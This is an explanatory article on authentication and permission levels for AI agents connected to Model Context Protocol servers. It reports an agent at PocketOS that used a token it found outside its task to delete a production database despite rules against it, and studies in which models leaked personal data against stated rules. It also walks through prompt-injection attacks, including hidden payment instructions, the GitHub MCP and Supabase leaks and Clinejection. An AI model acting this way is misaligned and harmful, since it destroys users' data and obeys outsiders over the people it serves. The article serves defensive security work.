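# Permissions and authentication for AI agents that use Model Context Protocol servers

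## The parts of an agent workflow and the levels of permission

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services such as mail, code hosting, databases and payment systems. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the current revision dates from 28 July 2026. A language model can use MCP to request an action on one of these services, read the result, and request another. An AI agent is an application that runs a model in this kind of loop to carry out a task.

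Letting an agent act on a real account requires both authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Banks and web services have long handled both for people and ordinary programs. Authenticating agents mostly requires applying known methods carefully, since more programs than usual stand between the user and the service. Authorization is harder because nobody knows in advance exactly which actions the agent will request.

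In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper at a small firm tells an agent to pay one supplier's invoice of €1,240. The agent has three mail tools (`search_mail`, `read_mail` and `send_mail`) and three accounting tools (`read_invoice`, `update_invoice` and `create_payment`). The `create_payment` tool pays from a bank account that holds €80,000.

### One tool call, from request to result

In MCP, the AI application is called the host. It connects to servers, which are programs that offer tools, meaning operations that the model can call. The host creates a separate client for each server, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client communicates with exactly one server. The bookkeeper's host therefore runs two clients, one for a mail server and one for an accounting server. The accounting server calls the bank's payment interface, which is a downstream service,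 meaning a service that an MCP server calls to do its work.

Before the model can call a tool, it needs to know that the tool exists. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a name, a description and a schema of the expected arguments for each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows this list to vary with the authorization on the request, so the accounting server can leave `create_payment` out for a caller who has no right to pay. The host puts the descriptions into the model's input next to the bookkeeper's instruction. The model might then search the mail for the invoice, read it, look up the matching record in the accounts, and finally produce a tool call like this one:

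```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "2291",
      "amount_eur": 1240,
      "to_account": "(the supplier's account number)"
    }
  }
}
```

At this point the model has only produced structured text, and no money has moved. The host decides whether to send the text. It may first show the bookkeeper the amount and account number and wait for approval. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

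If the host goes ahead, the client sends the request to the accounting server with an access token, a usually short-lived credential that shows what the caller may do. The token comes from an authorization server, which obtains the user's approval and issues tokens. The accounting server checks the token and the arguments, then calls the bank with a different credential, because MCP forbids a server to forward the client's token to the services behind it. The bank makes the payment and replies. The accounting server wraps the reply in a result with an error flag, and the client passes the result to the host. The model then reads the result and either reports back or picks its next call.

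The July revision of Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the session that linked successive requests. Each request now includes its own protocol version and client identity. A server therefore can't rely on an earlier approved call to authorize the next one, and over HTTP every request must include the token. The client identity can't replace the token because it is a name and version number that the client writes itself, and any program could write the same ones.

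### What a token proves

Model Context Protocol's *Understanding Authorization in MCP* shows the decoded contents of a token from a test installation. The token contains its issuer, the user it represents, its audience, its scope and its expiry time, which is sixty seconds after issue. The audience is the service the authorization server issued the token for, and no other service should accept it. A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`. The example is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies it from a log file can use it until it expires.

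The scope in that example, `mcp:tools`, covers every tool on the server. This is harmless there because the demonstration server can only add and multiply. If the firm's accounting server followed the same pattern, a token that let the agent look up an invoice would also let it empty the account.

A scope is only a label, and the server's code gives it an effect. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists treating the scopes in a token as sufficient, without any further check on the server, as a common mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* permits a server to work out the required scopes from the arguments of a request, so the accounting server could require one scope to pay €200 and another to pay €20,000. But its developers have to build that in, and the token alone cannot give the bookkeeper a finer permission than the server can recognise.

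### Local and remote servers

Much of this machinery is absent when the server runs on the user's own computer. The host starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (MCP's STDIO transport). The Model Context Protocol specification says such servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of following its authorization flow. The credential is often an API key in an environment variable. The agent can then do whatever the key permits. If the bookkeeper created a key with full rights to the accounts because that was the default, the agent has those rights too.

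A local server runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it, according to the Model Context Protocol security guidance. Unless someone confines it to a sandbox, it can probably also read files on the user's machine that have nothing to do with invoices.

A remote server is a network service that typically serves many clients, so it needs to tell their users apart. To do this, MCP uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets users authorize one program to act on their account in another without giving it their password. The user approves the request in a browser, and the authorization server issues the token.

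Authorization is optional in MCP, even for remote servers. The guidance strongly recommends it where a server handles user data such as mail or documents, or where an organisation needs to audit who did what, but a server without it still conforms to the protocol. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,973 live remote servers found through two security search engines. Of these, 3,233 (about 41 per cent) offered their tools to anyone who connected, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 relied on fixed tokens or API keys. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, though one exposed over 5,000 internal business records. The 41 per cent figure should therefore not be read as the share of real company accounts that are open. Still, a buyer cannot tell from a server's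 use of MCP whether it checks its callers.

### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

Suppose the firm had written an ordinary program to pay its invoices and given it a token that allows any payment up to the account balance. The program would use little of that permission, because its code calls `create_payment` in only one place, with the amount from the invoice record, after checking that a manager has signed. Anyone at the firm can confirm this by reading the code. Both the token and the code limit the program, so if the code is correct, the token's broad permission may never matter.

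When an agent holds an access token, the token's permissions are the only limit on which calls it can make. MCP's designers describe tools as "model-controlled": the model discovers and calls them based on how it interprets the context and the user's request. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) likewise notes that after configuration, the agent chooses which servers and features to use, so no one can know in advance which calls it will make. Its choices also depend partly on text written by other people. For example, an agent paying a supplier has to read the supplier's mail.

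Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that companies have dealt with delegated access and unattended background jobs for years, and that established OAuth practice carries over to agents. This seems right for authentication, since finding the correct authorization server, or checking which server issued a response, is the same job whether or not a model is involved. But OAuth only determines which actions a token holder may take, and the holder still chooses among them. That was usually good enough for ordinary programs, because programmers had already made the choice. Tabata also notes that agents evaluate intermediate results and keep working long after the user's first request, so they continue to make these choices after the user has left.

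Outsiders exploit this through prompt injection, which is text in the content an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is hard to prevent. A database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart, and programmers used that separation to stop SQL injection, an older kind of attack in which data ran as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. Developers can reduce the risk by marking outside content or training the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

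Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay the full outstanding balance of €9,800 to a new account because the supplier has supposedly changed banks. A bookkeeper who noticed this would phone the supplier. The model may ignore the instruction, flag it, or produce a `create_payment` call with the new account number.

The sender of the mail has no rights over the firm's bank account, but the agent does and uses them on the sender's behalf. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks authority leads it to use its own. (MCP's security guidance applies the term to a more specific OAuth attack on servers that act as go-betweens, which has the same structure.) Authentication doesn't prevent this. The token is genuine, its audience is correct, and its scope covers payments, so the accounting server receives a payment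 request with valid credentials from the bookkeeper's agent.

David C concludes that the impact of an injection equals the worst case of giving an attacker direct access to the tools. A firm can therefore compare permissions by assuming that an injection has succeeded and asking what the attacker could do, without having to guess how easily the model is tricked. This gives only an upper bound on the damage, so a firm weighing the cost of controls also needs some idea of how often such attacks succeed. The same bound covers plain mistakes, such as an agent misplacing a decimal point and paying €12,400.

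David C also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule would stop the agent from paying the invoice, because the supplier has no right to pay itself out of the firm's account, and an agent that has read the supplier's mail would have no more privileges than the supplier. To keep the rule's purpose and still get the invoice paid, someone has to set the limits of the payment without relying on the mail's contents. How tight those limits are depends on what the permission specifies.

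### Five levels of permission

Permissions can be sorted into five levels by what they apply to: a whole server, a tool, the values of a tool's arguments, a task, or a flow of data between tools. This is a working classification and not part of the protocol. A permission is broad when it covers more actions, resources or argument values than the task needs. For the first four levels, one can state the worst case in euros, assuming the bank sets no limits of its own and allows no overdraft.

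| Level | Example of a grant | Most that one call can lose | Most that all calls can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Everything the accounting server offers | €80,000, to any account | €80,000 |
| Tool | `read_invoice` and `create_payment` | €80,000, to any account | €80,000 |
| Argument values | Payments of up to €5,000 to 40 approved suppliers | €5,000, to an approved supplier | €80,000, in 16 payments |
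| Task | One payment of €1,240 to this supplier's account | €1,240 | €1,240 |

**Whole-server grants** are in everyday use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives an example in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, give its tools blanket access to act for them, which may include reading and writing in all their repositories, public and private. A whole-server grant can also widen after the user has approved it. If the accounting server adds a tool next month that creates new users, the old grant covers that tool too. The NSA warns that a connected server can often change its capabilities without anyone approving the change.

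**Tool.** Moving from server-level to tool-level permission does not reduce the possible loss in the table, because the task needs `create_payment`, the one dangerous tool. Withholding `update_invoice` still helps the firm, since a misled agent can then no longer overwrite the bank details on a record or mark an unpaid invoice as paid to hide what it did. An agent that only has to list overdue invoices can do without `create_payment`, and then it cannot lose any of the €80,000 by its own calls.

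**Argument values.** A €5,000 limit on each payment does not limit the total loss. Sixteen payments of €5,000 would empty the account, and with 40 approved suppliers, the agent could send each payment to a different one. To limit the total, the firm has to add a second limit, such as €10,000 a day. The supplier list restricts who can receive the money. An outsider who is not on the list gets nothing, and the firm can probably recover an overpayment from a supplier it knows. This holds only if the list contains account numbers. If it contains names and the model fills in the account number, the white-type attack still works for any payment up to €5,000.

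**Task.** Here the permission matches the bookkeeper's instruction: this amount, to this account, once. Without the limit to one payment, the agent could make 64 payments of €1,240, taking €79,360 and leaving €640. Even a perfect task-level grant doesn't protect against a forged invoice, which the agent would pay as instructed. Something also has to turn the instruction into a grant, and if it takes the account number from the supplier's mail, whoever wrote the mail decides which account the agent can pay. Such narrow permissions also make the agent less useful, because it must stop and ask if the supplier has added a €15 late fee, and every new invoice needs a new grant. A firm that pays three invoices a month will hardly notice, but one that pays three thousand may prefer limits on the arguments and accept the larger exposure.

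**Flow of data between tools.** The fifth level covers combinations of calls that may each be harmless, so it has no figure in euros. For example, an agent might have no access to the accounting server, only its three mail tools. The bookkeeper has good reasons to let it search mail, read mail and send replies. But an injected instruction can make the agent find messages about salaries and send them to an address outside the firm. No limit on `read_mail` alone or `send_mail` alone describes this problem. A rule that text from internal mail may not go into a message to an outside address would prevent it.

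MCP Blog (2026) described proposals to let a server label tools that return sensitive data and, separately, tools that can send data out of the system, such as email. The existing labels don't cover sensitive data, and they use one label for both tools that read untrusted text and tools that send data out. Better labels would help a host spot a risky pair of tools. But the server supplies them, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat such annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a host cannot rely on labels alone.

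The servers cannot control the flow themselves either, because MCP's design doesn't give a server access to the whole conversation or to the other servers. The host controls whatever passes between them. This protects privacy, but it also means that the mail server cannot detect that an account number in its messages has ended up in a payment. The host, or some other component with access to the traffic of both servers, has to enforce the rule. The design does not guarantee that hosts do so, and the NSA observes that clients may share information freely among servers that have no direct connection to each other.

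Flow rules also matter for the payment. If the firm lets `to_account` take its value only from the supplier records, the white-type attack fails whatever the amount. The attack could still work if the agent can use `update_invoice` to copy the attacker's number from the mail into a record and then read it back. A rule that checks only the last step would allow that payment because the account number came from the records.

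## When broad grants lead to misuse

A broad permission causes damage only when something uses access that the task didn't need. In the cases that companies and researchers documented in 2025 and 2026, this happened because the agent read text containing a planted instruction, the model made a mistake, or a thief had a copy of the token. These causes need different remedies. For example, tying a token to its rightful holder stops a thief from using it but doesn't stop a misled agent, since that agent is the rightful holder.

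The two cases that involve MCP servers, one at GitHub and one at Supabase, are demonstrations by researchers. The real losses came through an automated build system, a direct request to a hosting company, and two OAuth integrations. Those losses are still relevant to MCP because agents that use MCP servers hold the same kinds of credentials.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company staged through GitHub's official MCP server. The test account had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing an injected instruction, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instruction, read the private repositories, and published what it found in a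 pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read. The leak included the name of a private project, a plan to move to South America, and a salary.

The proof of concept exploited the agent's blanket access to the user's repositories, which Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* traces to a single token. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, the attack needed no bug in the server. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak because the agent could not have read anything private.

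Invariant Labs recommends limits of this kind but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. It proposes a rule, which its own product enforces, that an agent may access only one repository per session. A developer could then keep access to twenty repositories without the agent being able to move text between them within a session. Human approval is also an unreliable safeguard, because although Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

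In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server now scans the inputs of tool calls in public repositories and blocks any call that contains an exposed secret, unless the user chooses to go ahead. This would catch a password being written to a public pull request, but would probably miss other private information, such as a salary.

The Supabase case follows the same pattern with a more powerful credential. Supabase provides databases to developers, and General Analysis showed how its MCP server could leak the data in them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent queries the database as `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see. One ticket contains an injected instruction that makes the agent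 copy private data into a text field the attacker can read.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. It also conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. So the row-level security rules were in force but didn't apply to the agent's role.

Narrower grants would have stopped this attack. Supabase's read-only mode blocks the write that carried the data out, and a role subject to row-level security would have hidden any rows a support worker isn't allowed to see. Supabase still calls injection its main concern in read-only mode. That concern is reasonable, because an agent that can't write to the database may have another tool that sends data out. The company also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and screening them with classifiers.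 These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and Supabase now advises keeping agents away from production data altogether.

Planted instructions led to a security breach at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, the company set up an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands and edit files. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited it eight days later to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program.

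The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the machine of anyone who updated. Cline's post-mortem, which skybrian (2026) quotes, reports that this was the only change and that the exposure lasted about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads, which may not equal the number of machines affected. Khan (2026) notes in *Clinejection* that the flaw would have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers.

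Cline had given the sorting job no access to the secrets for publishing releases (Willison, 2026). But the job shared a build cache with jobs that published nightly test versions and did have such secrets, so an intruder could reach those jobs by tampering with the cache. Khan found that the nightly credentials carried the same rights as those for production releases, because the marketplaces' credential systems did not distinguish between them. An agent that sorts issues needs only to read them and attach labels. Without a shell and file-writing tools, it would have had no obvious way to reach the cache.

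### A mistake with no attacker

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. According to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* (2026), a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a company's founder, Crane, describes how an agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove internet domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent deleted the volume with a single request that took nine seconds. The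 newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so the next morning rental firms had no record of customers who came to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane emphasizes the model's explanation that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation that a model generates afterwards, on request, is weak evidence of what caused the call. The rest of Crane's account is more reliable. The agent sent the request despite running under written rules against destructive commands.

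Crane and Railway disagree about which narrower grant would have prevented this. Crane claims that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the company also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

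Abdelwahab and Crane may both be partly right. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, while Crane objects mostly to what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to change domains in production, a token limited to the production environment might still have allowed the deletion. A token that could only change domains would have prevented it. A token limited to staging would have too, if the domain work was there.

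Nobody had given the agent this token, but the agent could read files on the disk and send web requests, so its effective permission was the broadest one it could find. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard, and customers can undo them until then.

### Stolen tokens

In August 2025 thieves obtained OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent. Drift connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the campaign to at least 8 to 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of data, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August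 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token.

No model made a mistake here, and the thieves did not need the chat agent. They queried records that included support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. A token limited to the records Drift used would have reduced each firm's loss, though a support tool presumably needs support cases, which are likely to contain pasted passwords. A sender-constrained token might have protected the firms better. It works only with proof of a private key held by the legitimate client, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without also stealing the key.

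Limits on access contained a smaller part of the same theft. On 9 August the thieves used other Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the thieves couldn't have reached any other account at the same companies, because each token covered only an account that somebody had connected to Drift.

An intruder at Vercel, a hosting company, faced fewer limits in April 2026. Context.ai, which makes an AI office product, said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It said an intruder appears to have used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Field Effect adds that Vercel was not a corporate customer of Context.ai, so the employee had signed up independently. Trend Micro (2026) traces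 the intrusion from an infected machine at an outside vendor to the environment variables of Vercel's customers, settings where developers often keep keys.

If the employee had granted access only to the files they wanted help with, the intruder probably couldn't have reached the rest. A company rule against staff approving such requests might have had the same effect. The details are somewhat uncertain because they come largely from Context.ai, which lost the token and hedged its own account.

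### One request under four kinds of permission

None of these cases includes a comparison with a narrower grant. Nobody reran the PocketOS task with a domain-only token, for example. Even running an agent once with each token wouldn't show whether the narrower one prevented harm, because a language model chooses its requests partly at random. The agent might try to delete a file in the run with the broad token and only read it in the run with the narrow one, in which case the difference would be due to chance, not the permissions.

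Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoids this through paired replay, which takes one request from the model and submits it unchanged under different permissions. One scenario begins with a request to read `inventory.csv` and summarise it. The model makes a call that fetches the file, and the result includes planted text with a request for the contents of `payroll.csv`. The test bed then freezes the action, resource and arguments of the model's next request and submits them four times, resetting the files, mailboxes, calendars and accounts to the same state before each submission.

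The four conditions work as follows:

- The broad bearer token has a valid signature, audience and expiry time, but doesn't restrict actions or resources.
- The scoped token also lists what the task permits, which here is reading `inventory.csv` and nothing else.
- The sender-constrained token carries the same list and requires proof of a private key with each request. It uses a standard called DPoP.
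- The policy engine, software that allows or refuses requests by written rules, checks the same list outside the service. Hagverdiyev used Open Policy Agent, a widely known one.

In the `inventory.csv` scenario, the model requested the payroll file. The service returned it under the broad token and refused the request under the other three conditions. A tool-level permission would have made no difference, because the same tool reads both files.

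The main experiment has 128 hand-written scenarios, eight for each combination of four kinds of tool (files, calendar, mail and payments) and four attacker goals (destruction, disclosure, an outside effect such as a sent message, and wider access). It ran each scenario ten times on each of five open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters and can run on a local machine. This produced 6,374 valid decisions made after the model had read the planted text.

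| Model | Requests outside the task | Of these, executed under the broad token | Harmful executions as a share of valid decisions | Safe next step after refusal under the scoped token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 595 of 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 484 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 491 of 629 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 83 of 154 |
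| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 113 of 113 |
| All five | 2,054 | 1,649 | 25.9% | 1,766 of 2,054 |

Under the broad token, about four in five requests outside the task succeeded. The remaining 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a model naming a calendar that didn't exist, and Hagverdiyev rightly doesn't count them as blocked by permissions. The top three models are too close to rank, since the 95 per cent interval for Gemma alone runs from 27.3 to 43.8 per cent. Mistral and Qwen3 are clearly lower.

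Under each of the other three conditions, the service refused all 2,054 tool requests that the task did not permit and allowed all 2,463 that it did. The median request took 14 to 24 milliseconds under the policy engine and about two under the broad token, a difference nobody waiting for a language model would notice.

After each refusal, the model received the error and got one more decision. Hagverdiyev counts the model as having recovered safely if it then made a permitted call that succeeded, or made no call. Recovery rates ranged from 54 per cent (Mistral) to 100 per cent (Qwen3) and were almost the same under the sender-constrained token and the policy engine. No second attempt did any harm. But the rates are weak evidence of how useful the agent remains under a narrow grant, because they count giving up as recovery and the experiment did not score whether the user got the summary.

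### How much the zero proves

The zero follows almost entirely from the design. Let *I* be the set of requests that the task permits. The experiment counts a request *q* as harmful according to this formula, in which each bracket equals 1 if its contents are true and 0 if they are false:

*H*(*q*) = [*q* is outside *I*] × [the service executes *q*]

A service with a scoped token executes *q* only if *q* is inside *I*. One of the two brackets must then be zero whatever the model does, so *H* is zero for every request. Only a bug in the enforcement code could have made it nonzero. The lack of wrongly refused requests was also built into the test, because the same hand-written list defined both what counted as permitted and what the service allowed. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the zero was to be expected.

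For the same reason, the tie among the three narrow conditions is not evidence that sender constraint is unnecessary. The main experiment included no token theft. The service passed all eight separate checks for theft and related tampering, including one in which a thief had the token but lacked the key.

The broad-token column is more informative because the design did not determine its results in advance. Planted text led these models to choose actions outside their task in about a third of valid decisions, and the broad token allowed most of those actions to be completed. It is uncertain how far these results apply to a working agent, because the models are small, the scenarios are synthetic and in English, and a person wrote and checked the list of permissions for each task.

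Even paired replay improved precision less than Hagverdiyev had hoped. Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise because random variation common to both sides cancels out, but here one side was always zero, so there was no shared variation to cancel. Simulated evaluations that drew fresh requests for each condition had nearly the same error as paired replay, within 0.02 percentage points.

A small extension of the main experiment used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests agents on realistic tasks with planted attacks. Llama 3.2 3B attempted three banking tasks and three calendar look-ups. The benchmark's scorer flagged a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under broad permissions and in none of 24 under scoped ones. The model finished the user's task in five of the broad runs and six of the scoped runs. Without any attack, it finished only nine of 24 under either condition, so scoping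 didn't visibly reduce its usefulness, which was already low. The result agrees with the main experiment but adds little support, because only 15 of the broad runs and 17 of the scoped runs reached the planted text, and the 24 runs repeat the same six tasks.

Hagverdiyev also tried two larger hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI and Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. After reading the planted text, Luna made 253 valid decisions and Muse Spark made 234, none of which fell outside the task. The service had nothing to refuse, so these runs couldn't be used to compare permissions.

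This result is encouraging for those models against those attacks, but the attacks were simple, fixed texts that nobody strengthened after they failed. The 128 scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. A firm that processes three thousand supplier emails a month would want a tighter bound. Invariant Labs also misled a large commercial model with a fairly simple injection, and the agent at PocketOS misused its access without any injection.

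### Misuse inside the permitted scope

Hagverdiyev's scopes list actions and resources, so they can't stop an agent from misusing an action on the list. In an early trial run, the agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both because it didn't limit the number of payments.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested a subtler kind of misuse, in which the agent calls a permitted tool for its proper purpose but puts information into the arguments that doesn't belong there. The task was to draft a neutral product offer. The model's input included a fictitious customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and the tool's arguments had fields where these would fit. The researchers varied two things:

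- Pressure to disclose came in six levels. At the lowest the fields were simply empty, and at the highest a planted memo claimed that a compliance lead had made them mandatory.
- The privacy rule in the prompt came in four levels, from no rule at all to one that named the prohibited fields and ranked itself above any memo.

Each of five models ran each combination once, for 120 sessions in all. A session counted as a leak if any of the four values appeared word for word in the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked most often, in 75 per cent of its sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, in 20.8 per cent. Haiku's figure somewhat understates its leak rate, because ten of its 24 responses contained no readable arguments and were counted as no leak. Five of the 14 readable responses leaked.

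The overall rates include sessions in which nobody had told the model to withhold anything, and calling a filled-in form a violation seems harsh in those cases. The fairer figure is 40 leaks in the 90 sessions with a stated rule. Leaks fell as the rules became firmer, from 18 of 30 sessions under a general request to minimise data to 14 of 30 under a ban on the named fields and 8 of 30 under the strictest wording. Under that wording, the two DeepSeek models never leaked, but the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions, so a prompt that works on one model may not work on another. In sessions with a leak, the model disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four values.

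An operator who reads only what the model writes alongside its call could miss these leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the researchers' markers for exception language didn't appear in any of those responses. The researchers found no sign of a more hidden kind of leak, in which a customer's income affects the product tier the model chooses. They varied the income across 60 calls to two models, and the models chose the same tier every time.

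One synthetic task with a single session per combination is weak evidence for any particular rate. Dong and colleagues also don't separate the effect of the planted memo from the models' ordinary tendency to fill in an empty field, so some of these leaks might have happened without an attacker. They captured the arguments locally without executing the calls, so no data was sent. Still, the study shows that an agent can break a stated rule while using only its permitted tools, a kind of failure the paired-replay experiment was not built to detect.

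In the bookkeeper's office, this could happen in a reply to the supplier. `send_mail` is a permitted tool and the supplier is a permitted recipient, but the supplier asks for the firm's current bank balance "for verification" and the agent includes it. Removing a field from a tool's schema works when no caller needs that field, but `send_mail` needs the email body. Someone therefore has to write a rule about which information may go to whom.

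Dong and colleagues built a monitor for such rules. In a small test, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed the three permitted ones. But the calls were replayed, and every protected value in them already had a complete label, so the test showed whether the monitor's parts worked together, not how it would perform with a live agent.

### When narrowing a grant helps

A broad grant causes harm only when several conditions coincide. The agent must be able to reach a credential that permits a harmful action its task doesn't require. Planted text or a mistake must lead the agent to take that action, or someone must steal the credential and use it directly. Every person or program that could stop the request must fail to do so, and the effect must be hard to undo. At PocketOS, all of this happened in nine seconds. If the 48-hour delay had already applied to Railway's API, the company could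 have reversed the same mistake, made with the same token, by clicking "undo".

Stealing data by injection requires three elements, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For example, an agent whose token opens nothing private can read strangers' issues and post in public without this risk. The bookkeeper's three mail tools combine all three elements. If the agent could only save drafts for the bookkeeper to send, it would have no way to send information out, provided the bookkeeper reads each draft before sending it.

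Nobody knows how often these conditions occur together in practice. The incidents became known because they went badly, no one counts the agents that have excessive permissions but cause no harm, and the experimental rates depend on attacks that researchers wrote. The cases do indicate that a narrower grant would have changed the outcome in both MCP demonstrations, probably at Vercel, and at PocketOS if Railway could have issued the right kind of token.

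Narrowing an agent's permissions helps little when the harmful act uses only permissions the task needs. The duplicate payment, the forged invoice and the bank balance in a legitimate reply are examples, and they call for limits on counts, sources and data flows. Narrowing also helps little when a broader credential is within reach. Cline withheld its publishing secrets from the sorting agent, but the shared cache left another way to get them.

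In the Drift theft, the thieves took tokens for the accounts of hundreds of organisations from one vendor. Each customer could limit only its own token's permissions. A firm with a narrow grant would have lost less, but it could not have prevented the theft or protected the other customers.

Finally, broad access to some systems puts little at risk. If an agent queries only a test database of invented customers, a token with narrower permissions for that database is hardly worth the effort. The firm would do better to check that the key to the production database isn't stored in a file on the same machine.

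## Connecting an agent to an MCP server with OAuth

To apply a narrow grant, a server must identify which client sent a request and which user approved it. For remote servers, MCP's rules for this are based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. Suppose the bookkeeper's host is a desktop program named Desk Agent, which has never connected to the accounting server at `https://accounting.example/mcp`. The bookkeeper starts the OAuth flow by pasting that address into Desk Agent. When the flow ends, Desk Agent has a token for the accounting server, and the bookkeeper has entered a password only on the authorization server's login page.

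In ordinary OAuth, as Model Context Protocol's blog explains, an application's developer chooses the service and can register with it in advance. In MCP, the user chooses the server, and that server specifies which authorization server to use. Desk Agent's developers may not know either server, and an attacker could run both, so several of the checks below matter more in MCP.

### Finding the authorization server

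Desk Agent starts by sending a request without a token, and the accounting server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://accounting.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="invoices:read payments:create"
```

A 401 reply means that the request had no valid token. The `scope` value lists the permissions the client should request. The address leads to the server's protected resource metadata, a short document that lists the authorization servers it trusts:

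```json
{
  "resource": "https://accounting.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example"]
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) lets a server leave the document's address out of its reply. The client then looks for the document at two standard locations on the server's domain. Either way, the client gets the login address from the server itself. Dissanayaka (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that this keeps the agent from guessing the login address or accepting a false one, such as a link in a supplier's email.

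Desk Agent next fetches the authorization server's own metadata, again from a standard location:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://login.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.example/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
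}
```

The client must check that `issuer` is identical to the address it used to find the document. Without this check, an attacker could publish metadata that combines the issuer `https://login.example` with the attacker's own token endpoint. Desk Agent later uses the issuer to check where a reply came from, so a false issuer would defeat that check.

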